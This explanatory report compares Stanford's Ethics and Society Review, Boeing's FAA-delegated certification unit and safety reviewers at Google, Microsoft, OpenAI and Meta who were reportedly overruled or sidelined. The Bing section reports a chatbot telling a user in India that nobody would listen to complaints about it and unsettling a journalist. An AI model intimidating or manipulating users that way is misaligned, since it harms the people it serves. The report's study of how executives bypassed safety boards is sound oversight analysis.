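In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the scheme, which several of them founded, and its first year. They explain that AI research rarely reached an ethics board because the Common Rule covers only research about people. Boards like Stanford's treat a study of an algorithm as research about the algorithm, even if a government could later use the algorithm to track dissidents.

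Researchers can get into the same habit. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, a bioethicist and one of the panel's four chairs, described a team developing wearable robots. The team had thought carefully about the people who would test the robots, but not about the privacy problems that might arise once people wore them outside the laboratory.

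The idea for the panel came from a failed grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher, remarked in an email about it that the ethics boards had a narrow remit. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, realised that AI researchers who never dealt with an ethics board still had to apply for funding.

Funders already asked applicants about the effects of their work, but mostly about the benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that forms full of phrases like "public benefit" give applicants little incentive to mention harm.

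### From a one-page statement to the grant

The review has six steps:

1. The researchers add a statement of about one page to their application. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and what the researchers will do about them.
2. HAI judges the applications on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from a nearby field and one from a different one. They write comments and give a score for their level of concern, which the researchers don't see.
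4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects and asks other teams to reply.
5. Those teams answer the panel's questions and may promise changes. If the answers don't satisfy the panel, it asks again.
6. The panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The early panellists were professors from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, anthropology, history and philosophy. Seven professors and two staff members served in 2021–22. The panel had no members from outside the university, and its founders called the lack of community representatives an obvious limitation.

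Panellists may have to work with the people whose grants they delay, so the first comments go out anonymously and the chairs handle all later correspondence.

The panel can delay a grant on its own authority, but it can only advise HAI to refuse one. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's executive leaders decide, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020*. A team that HAI turned down could still do the same work with another funder's money. The founders mention this option in reply to the worry that the panel threatens academic freedom, but it also limits what the panel can prevent.

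### The first 41 proposals

In its first year, the panel reviewed six proposals for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to reply to its comments. Three projects went through more than one round, and the panel eventually supported all 41.

In one of the large projects, researchers planned to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and which students the data would represent. It was also concerned that rewarding the system for keeping students engaged over the long term, as the team planned, might teach it to concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them on diverse groups and consult experts in educational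 equity. At that stage they only had to revise a plan, whereas making the same changes after a year of collecting data in schools could have meant starting again.

The panel got less from a team that wanted to measure stress at work. The researchers acknowledged that oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance, but offered little more than a promise to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they explained how they would protect their own data, but not what should happen once someone sold the technology. They then promised that every paper from the project would describe the technology's privacy protections and explain why they mattered. The panel accepted this, although such employers could ignore the papers' advice.

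In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists noticed risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned. The panel cleared 18 of those 26 without asking for a reply. Many of these risks may have been minor, but the researchers were free to do nothing about them.

Forty-one approvals in a row don't prove that the panel would never oppose a grant. A panel that opposed 7% of proposals on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of supporting all 41. Bernstein and colleagues report that at least one panellist wanted to veto several projects. The panel's approach was to keep negotiating and to recommend against funding only as a last resort.

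### What the researchers said had changed

The founders surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and received answers from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Because the sample is small, *Ethics and society review*, the version of the paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, gives a wide 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't answer, the share would fall to roughly 38%.

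Everyone who answered was willing to go through the review again, which surprised Bernstein, who had expected complaints about red tape. But 37% of the researchers whose projects the panel had cleared in the first round would do so only if HAI required it, while all those who had gone through further rounds would do so voluntarily. The Stanford Daily later reported that researchers from all 16 projects with further rounds would return voluntarily, but the survey covered only seed grants, so at most ten of the 16 could have answered.

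Interviews with 16 of the researchers give a more modest picture of the changes:

| Effect on the project's design | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Could name a concrete change | 4 |
| Too early to name one, but expected some influence | 6 |
| No change | 5 |
| Might have changed it, but had already collected the data | 1 |

Two of the four concrete changes were significant. One engineering team was rethinking its whole project around privacy after what a member called a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel. But a researcher who had gone through several exchanges felt the last one was busy work, because the questions were never going to alter the design. The survey's word "influenced" could cover both a new research question and a useful conversation. Work can also begin before the grant arrives, as it did for the researcher who had already collected the data.

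People outside the panel and the grant programme conducted the interviews, which probably made it easier for the researchers to be frank. The researchers still had reasons to be kind, because the panel had supported all their projects and one of its chairs was a dean who supervised some of them. She took no part in analysing the answers. A few researchers said they had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand or followed a similar group that skipped the review.

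The answers are good evidence that grant winners will tolerate a page of writing and a week or two of questions, but weak evidence that the projects became safer. Researchers can sincerely report a change that makes no difference to anyone outside the university. HAI could learn more by asking independent experts to compare project plans from before and after the review, without telling them which is which.

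Eleven interviewees thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, though five of them wanted it to try hard to reach agreement first. Engineers tended to be more hesitant. One medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel should have because, unlike an ethics board, it would not get into real trouble for approving too many harmful experiments.

### Later years and the search for imitators

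The panel has changed what it asks of applicants more than it has changed its own powers. Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the founders began to require a plan for dealing with it. In later instructions, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, Stanford Ethics and Society Review asks for a general principle and a specific design decision for each risk, and lists common risks with examples of both. It also tells applicants to leave out risks to the study's own participants, which took up much of the early statements and should be handled by an ethics board. It describes the panel as "a coach, not a reviewer".

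By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was a risk in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These numbers come from comments that the panel's supporters sent to the National Science Foundation after Congress had told it to consider ethical and social risks when judging proposals. The supporters wrote that the panel tells a project's funder when the benefits don't outweigh the risks. They didn't say how often it had done so or whether any researchers had lost a grant as a result.

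Their best example is a project to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel urged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for help without being told to. Researchers might have been slower to return to a panel that could cancel their project.

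The requirement was still in force in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and asked for a one-page statement. The call lists the panel's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria, along with others such as novelty and intellectual merit, and doesn't explain what happens if they conflict. In the first year, an engineer had worried that the review would become a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, for a competition run with Stanford's Hoover Institution, requires a shorter ethics statement of one to three paragraphs.

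The founders hoped that other universities and companies would copy the panel, and CASBS's *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022) reports that a foundation gave money to expand it. Within Stanford, the panel has taken requests from researchers outside the grant competition, and its staff began to extend it to other fields. There is little public evidence that another university has adopted it, and the 2024 comments to the National Science Foundation mention none. The workload may be one obstacle. Magnus said that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000, and the panel relied on professors with other jobs.

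The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, a much larger funder, used a similar approach that was not copied from Stanford's. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the programme put every proposal it was considering for funding through an ethics procedure. Applicants filled in a checklist, and two or more outside experts screened the proposals that needed a closer look. A funder can evidently run such checks on a large scale if it pays for the staff and sorts the easy cases first.

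### How far a hold on money reaches

A hold on funding is easy to enforce because the money isn't paid out until someone releases it, so nobody at Stanford has to go into a laboratory to stop the work. The hold also gives researchers who want their grant a reason to answer the panel's questions.

The hold also comes early in a project, whereas AI conferences review finished work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others on conditions. By then the researchers had built their systems, and the conference could block only publication. Stanford's panel can ask researchers to use a different dataset before they collect the one they planned. Since the hold delays a project by a week or two, even a fairly small chance of avoiding serious harm could justify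 it.

Because the panel acts early, it can judge only a plan. It can ask whose data will train a tutoring system, but it can't see how the finished system treats struggling students. Bernstein and colleagues intended to check projects each year through the researchers' reports to HAI, but a seed grant lasts one year, so the check would come when the money had run out. The final report described in the 2026 call covers findings, impact, future plans and publications, but not whether the team kept its promises to the panel. An ethics board, by comparison, must approve most changes to a study before the researchers make them.

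HAI's grant process already has a stage that would suit a second hold. Under Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, a team receives up to $500,000 for its first year and then competes for up to $2 million more over the next two years. To get the later money, it must submit a progress report, present its work in public and attend an interview. HAI could also ask the panel whether the team had kept its commitments, though the call doesn't mention the panel when it describes this stage.

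Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to other resources, such as permission to hire staff. Processors would probably work better for an AI company, because a research team can't train a large model without them and would struggle to get them elsewhere. If the company released them in batches, reviewers could look at the partly trained model before the team received the next batch.

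## Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft for the regulator

Boeing has more than 1,000 reviewers who work beside its engineers, whereas Stanford's panel reads about a page on each project before the work starts. Boeing's reviewers can withhold approval from a design or a finished aircraft, and they are the closest large example of a paired review team. Boeing pays them, but they give approvals on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States.

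The FAA calls this arrangement an Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA. According to the FAA's *AC ODA Policy External FAQs* (2026), an ODA lets an organisation do specified work on the agency's behalf in areas such as engineering, manufacturing and airworthiness. Boeing has had one since 2009. Much of what outsiders know about Boeing's ODA comes from the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the February 2024 report of an expert panel that Congress ordered.

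### What a member can refuse

Boeing proposes the members of its ODA unit, and since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new one who works on designs. Some members inspect parts and aircraft, while others approve designs and witness tests. Suppose Boeing's engineers want approval for a new part of the flight controls:

1. The engineers prepare documents and tests to show that the part meets the safety rules.
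2. A member of the unit checks this evidence and decides whether the part complies.
3. If she decides that it doesn't, the engineers can change the part, bring better evidence or dispute her reading of the rules.
4. A dispute can go to the FAA team that oversees Boeing's unit, and above it to FAA managers.

While the member makes her decision, the law treats her as separate from Boeing. Regulations in the eCFR require Boeing to give her enough authority to do the work and to keep other duties and interference from affecting it. The FAA also reserves some decisions for itself, and no member may issue a certificate until the FAA has made them.

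Members' complaints about pressure go instead to an office that Boeing has designated, which investigates and sends the FAA the results. A member can also complain directly to the FAA. The FAA's *N 8100.19*, a notice on interference, states that federal law now requires free communication between members and the agency.

The members belong to Boeing's safety office, which is part of an engineering and testing group. Their management line is therefore separate from that of the aircraft programmes, but the two meet higher up at Boeing.

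### Pressure during the approval of the 737 MAX

In November 2016, while seeking approval for the 737 MAX, Boeing ran a survey on undue pressure among the employees who certified its aircraft for the regulator. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and they appear in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff.

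More than 520 members took part. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the investigation, said in a letter to colleagues that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting pressure.

In his 2019 testimony, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, instead emphasised the survey's finding that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure. But members can understand the process and still be afraid to use it. Boeing's chief engineer testified that the company trained managers in how to treat members, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response to the survey and agreed with it.

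Boeing had little reason to exaggerate the problem in its own survey, but members who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer. If half the unit didn't answer and none of those members had felt pressure, the share would fall to about 20%, which is still high for people whose job is to refuse unsafe designs. The survey didn't establish how many members gave in, or whether they approved anything dangerous as a result. Members mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role as Boeing's technical experts and the FAA's representatives.

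The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight control software called MCAS had reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

In June 2016 Boeing engineers asked what would happen if bad sensor data set off the software, and whether pilots would have trouble if it kept activating. Their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or didn't deal with them adequately. According to Business Jet Traveler's summary of the committee's findings, a member of the unit raised concerns inside Boeing that year but didn't pass them on to the FAA. The agency didn't analyse the software in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. Members of the unit could refuse approval, but this warning stayed among people who also had a schedule to meet.

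Telling the FAA might not have been enough. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

Employees outside the unit had even less power to stop work. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were bypassing procedures. He recommended pausing the line and waited more than five weeks for a meeting. At the meeting, Pierson said that the military would stop in such conditions. By his account, the programme head replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early. The committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash, but they show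 the kind of schedule the unit's members worked under.

The FAA later alleged that from November 2017 to July 2019, employees in two ODA units reported to people who didn't hold approved positions in the ODA's management. It also alleged that other Boeing managers put undue pressure on ODA members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that includes both crashes. The agency proposed a fine of about $1.07 million.

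### What Congress and Boeing changed

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over who joins the unit. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, Boeing can't approve its own candidates, and the FAA must approve or reject each one within 30 days. The agency considers the candidate's technical knowledge, character and any recent record of serious violations. It can remove a member at any time for any reason it thinks appropriate.

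This makes it harder for Boeing to fill the unit with unqualified or compliant people. But Boeing still decides whom to propose, and the section on appointments doesn't give the FAA control over members' pay or promotions.

The same law made it illegal for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with members, and it lets the FAA fine them personally. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) defines interference as either "blatant or egregious" conduct meant to influence a member improperly, or other duties that conflict with her work for the FAA. This covers some kinds of pressure much better than others:

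| What happens to a member | Is it interference under this definition? |
|---|---|
| A manager threatens her before she decides | Yes |
| Boeing gives her design work that conflicts with her review | Yes |
| She gets a smaller raise the next year, with no reason given | Doubtful, and hard to prove |
| An FAA manager sides with Boeing without asking her | No |

With FAA's *N 8100.17* (2022), the agency applied the rules against interference to every company with an ODA, including those that don't make airliners.

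In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of the ODA from its design engineers and business units. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser to whom ODA members could take concerns about their work.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

The panel spent a year examining these reforms. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with employees of Boeing and the FAA. It concluded that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in pay and in furlough rankings, which help determine whom the company sends home without pay when work is short.

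Some members said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments without being asked. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reported that some employees told the panel that after they raised safety concerns, they didn't get a raise they had expected. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibited retaliation.

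Missing one raise can reduce a member's pay for years. Suppose a member earning $120,000 misses a 3% raise after refusing to approve a part. She loses $3,600 in the first year and, if her salary never catches up, at least $72,000 over 20 years. Her manager can always give another reason for withholding the raise. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the pay and promotion of a person who challenges a decision must not depend on whether that decision goes through. At Boeing, the company supervisor who controlled an engineering member's pay and career could also take part in the yearly audit of that member's work for the FAA.

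The new reporting lines sometimes existed only "on paper". Some engineering members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. When the panel asked for measurements that would show whether the reforms were working, Boeing provided none.

The FAA's panel also heard of cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both a member and the agency's own oversight team, without consulting either. These agreements are especially damaging because a member who refuses to approve a design relies on the FAA to support her against her employer. If she learns that Boeing can get FAA managers to overrule her, she has less reason to refuse next time.

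The panel described these cases but didn't count them, so its report can't show whether retaliation was common or rare. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. One panel member managed the FAA office that oversees Boeing and so was partly judging the agency's own work, but the panel still criticised FAA managers.

Protecting members from pressure had also discouraged discussion of whether designs complied. Members and other employees told the panel they hesitated because a heated discussion might look like interference. In some parts of the company, members couldn't exchange information openly with engineers during the design phase, when changes are cheapest. The panel wanted Boeing to make clear that members could advise engineers without giving up their independence.

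In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. The panel had given Boeing six months to produce a plan. The FAA's head cut that to 90 days, according to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing.

### The 737 MAX that a member found non-compliant

On September 12, 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft didn't comply with the applicable standards.

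The member had done the difficult technical part of the job and recognised the problem. The FAA didn't say whether the member then gave in, how the agency learned of the incident, or whether the employee who applied the pressure was a supervisor, who could have faced a personal fine. The incident happened well after Congress had banned interference, and around the time the expert panel was finishing its work. It shows that the ban hadn't ended interference, though one case can't show how often it happens.

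The proposed fines also covered hundreds of quality violations at two factories and two cases in which Boeing presented unairworthy aircraft for certificates. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposal and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had adopted the year before (Michigan Public, 2025).

The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, but $3.1 million is a small sum for Boeing. At the time, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 737 MAX jets a month. Spread over one month's production, the sum comes to about $83,000 per plane, and each plane sells for tens of millions. That limit, which the FAA had imposed after a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, gave Boeing a much stronger reason to satisfy the agency. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reported that the FAA had raised the limit to 47 a month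 by the summer of 2026.

### Why the FAA still delegates

The FAA would find it very hard to replace the members of Boeing's unit with its own staff, because it would need to hire many hundreds of engineers and inspectors in an industry that already struggles to recruit them. The expert panel found that experienced people were leaving both the unit and the FAA's oversight of it, and that training a new member takes a long time. New government employees would also know less about Boeing's designs than people who have worked on them for years. The panel wanted the FAA and Boeing to protect and train the members better, and didn't recommend abolishing the unit.

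The Alaska Airlines accident also shows that a government inspector isn't always a better safeguard. The FAA had taken over issuing the final airworthiness certificates for every 737 MAX in 2019, so its staff were responsible for certifying the nearly new plane that lost a panel. The certificate comes at the end of production, when many faults would be out of sight. Inspectors who spend less time on certificates can spend more time in the factory, where they may see a fault before other parts cover it. The FAA (2025) gave this as one reason for letting Boeing issue some certificates again from September 29, 2025.

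For the next several months, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing certificates. The FAA (2026) announced on July 17, 2026, that the two had produced comparable findings about production quality. Three days later, Boeing regained the right to issue certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had withdrawn that right for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems.

This was a sensible test because both sets of reviewers checked aircraft from the same production lines at about the same time. If Boeing's members had been much more lenient, the FAA should have found more problems in its own weeks. But the FAA gave no figures in its announcement, and both groups could have missed the same faults. Boeing's managers also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, which gave them an unusually strong reason to leave the members alone. The comparison is weak evidence about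 design approvals, which were the main problem with MCAS.

For designs, the FAA has kept more of the riskiest work for itself. On August 3, 2026, it approved the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, warnings to the crew and other new or safety-critical features. This uses the agency's limited staff where Boeing's judgement matters most, but such a long review is expensive for everyone involved.

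Boeing's members had some outside backing even when FAA managers failed to support them. Their authority came from the government, they could call the agency directly, and Boeing risked losing its right to certify aircraft if it mistreated them. A review team that an AI company set up on its own would have no such backing. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years in May 2025, so it will have to decide in 2028 whether to renew it again.

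## Reviewers overruled or sidelined at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta

Without a regulator like the FAA to back them, safety staff at AI companies reportedly were overruled, were denied information or computing power, or lost their jobs in four episodes between 2022 and 2025. Much of the evidence comes from former employees and anonymous sources, and the companies dispute parts of it.

### The edited assessment of Bard

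In early 2023 Google was rushing to release its own chatbot, Bard, to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. In February an employee wrote in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Another employee called Bard a "pathological liar", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

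Google's Responsible Innovation team, led by Jen Gennai, handled the formal review, assessing products against the company's AI principles. In March its reviewers concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. The New York Times reported that two of them had recommended blocking the launch, and that Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to the public that month.

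Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to advise for or against launching it. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"* reports that she said senior leaders from other groups had made the decision with her. They approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

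By Gennai's own account, the reviewers had less power than an ordinary adviser, who can at least recommend against a launch. Google removed that power by calling the launch an experiment, although the label would not change the false answers Bard gave people who tried it.

The edit matters even if Google's leaders would have launched Bard anyway. A leader who reads that reviewers want to block a product has to overrule them to approve it, and may later have to explain why. If he reads only a list of risks, he can approve the product without knowing that anyone objected. Under a binding veto, editing the document would not have been enough to clear the launch, because someone would still have had to override the veto.

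Launching Bard may have been reasonable, since Google warned users that the answers could be inaccurate and most false answers from a chatbot do little damage. The effect on the reviewers could last longer. 9to5Google cites Bloomberg's report that Google's AI ethics staff were "disempowered and demoralized", and that the company had told them not to get in the way of its generative AI tools. Reviewers told this will probably object less to the next product too, which may be more dangerous than Bard. Google replied that it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles. In January 2024 Wired reported that the company had split up the Responsible Innovation team and moved most of its members to its trust and safety department.

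### A test in India without the safety board's approval

Microsoft and OpenAI gave their joint reviewers more authority, at least on paper. In an account for the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, Microsoft said the two companies had established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. The board reviewed staff's written accounts of how they had looked for, measured and dealt with risks. It had reviewed several advanced models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In its description of the board, Microsoft named nobody who could overrule it.

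Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, said in a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. He had been told that in 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users. Kokotajlo said it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

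Fortune (2023) reported that, in a live test months before the wider launch, Microsoft's chatbot told a user in India called Gupta that nobody would listen to a complaint about it. After the launch in February 2023, it unsettled a New York Times journalist in much the same way. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", which may be true, but at least one user had already encountered the problem in the live test.

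Microsoft soon limited users to five messages per conversation and 50 a day, because the chatbot went wrong in long conversations. A board that had studied the complaints from India could have asked for that limit before the launch, and Microsoft would have lost little by it. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching the service unfinished, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*.

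Microsoft at first denied Kokotajlo's claims. A spokesman told the Times that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved GPT-4 before Microsoft released anything based on it. Microsoft had also told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with earlier models, so Gupta may have been talking to one of those. The Times later reported that Microsoft had withdrawn the denial and acknowledged that small tests had included an early version of GPT-4. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, part of its coverage of a 2026 trial, states as fact that GPT-4 was used in India.

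A checkpoint meant to protect the public has to come before the first outside user, even in a small trial. The people who ran the test may not have thought of it as a release, because a team may sincerely see a small trial as a way to gather evidence for a later review.

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI described a second attempt to get around a safety board. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later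 version of GPT-4, without a safety review.

The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). But it was deciding Musk's claims about the charity, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati was right. If she was, an executive could try to get a model past the board by misreporting legal advice. A company can make that harder at almost no cost by having the lawyers write to the board directly.

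The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had more power than any safety reviewer because they could fire the chief executive. They fired Altman in November 2023, and TechCrunch lists the Indian test among the red flags that led them to do so. Senior staff had also complained about his management. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", which made it hard for them to oversee him. Employees rebelled, Altman returned within days, and McCauley and several other directors who had removed him left the board.

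Under its own *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft watches its most capable models for early signs of dangerous abilities and examines them more deeply if it finds any. A model that it rates as high or critical risk needs further review and safeguards before deployment, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews models.

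### The computing power promised to the superalignment team

OpenAI's superalignment team did research and had no formal veto. The company created it in July 2023, under chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI also meant the team to be a check on the researchers who developed its models, according to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. Under a plan from December 2023, a separate advisory group reviewed safety reports, executives made the formal decisions about releases, and the board could reverse them, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

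OpenAI had publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen sources told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to that. Its quarterly computing budgets were far smaller, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that Murati and others took part in the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

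The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise could then have meant any of the following:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
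| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team a single unit in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule, and the team lasted less than a year. A fixed amount would also have become a smaller share of capacity as the company grew. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year from 100 units, the five units in the second row would have fallen from 5% of the total in the first year to 0.6% in the fourth. A review team would be safer with a set share of current capacity each quarter.

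OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Five of his sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, and then stopped coming to work. Another said the team had struggled from the beginning. Both accounts may be right. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over processors, so the team's budget depended on his standing in the company.

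Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would merge the team into its wider research. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones.

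There was a case for this reorganisation, because people who sit with a model's builders hear about problems sooner. OpenAI said it didn't want to keep the safety researchers apart from everyone else. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* takes the argument seriously while accepting that critics had reason for doubt. But unlike members of a paired review team, OpenAI's safety researchers joined the organisation whose leaders had refused their requests for processors.

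Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers left over the summer, including John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the company's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AI as capable as people, testified that OpenAI dissolved the team at the end of 2024. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that OpenAI had set up a new safety committee, with Altman among its leaders, within weeks of superalignment's end. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. Campbell conceded at the trial that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

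Employees leaving OpenAI could also forfeit shares they had already earned if they criticised the company or refused to sign an agreement never to do so. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he stood to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company promised to drop the clause. Even an unenforced clause can keep people quiet if they don't know that the company won't use it. Several of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their shares, so the clause probably also delayed public knowledge of the broken promise.

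### Meta's instant decisions

Meta's reviewers had a power much closer to a veto. For years, the company's product teams couldn't release an update to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp until risk assessors had approved it. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those that posed new kinds of risk or whose teams asked for human review.

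Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle novel and complex issues. But NPR reported that the documents showed the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The dispute is therefore mostly about which decisions count as low-risk, which Meta decides itself.

A company can sideline reviewers without overruling them if it doesn't send them every project. Suppose Meta's teams prepare 1,000 updates, 50 of them harmful, and human reviewers catch 80% of the harmful updates they see. They catch 40 if they review every update, but only 24 if an automated system sends them 100 updates that include 30 of the harmful ones. To match full human review, the system must stop 16 of the other 20 harmful updates, using answers from people who want to launch.

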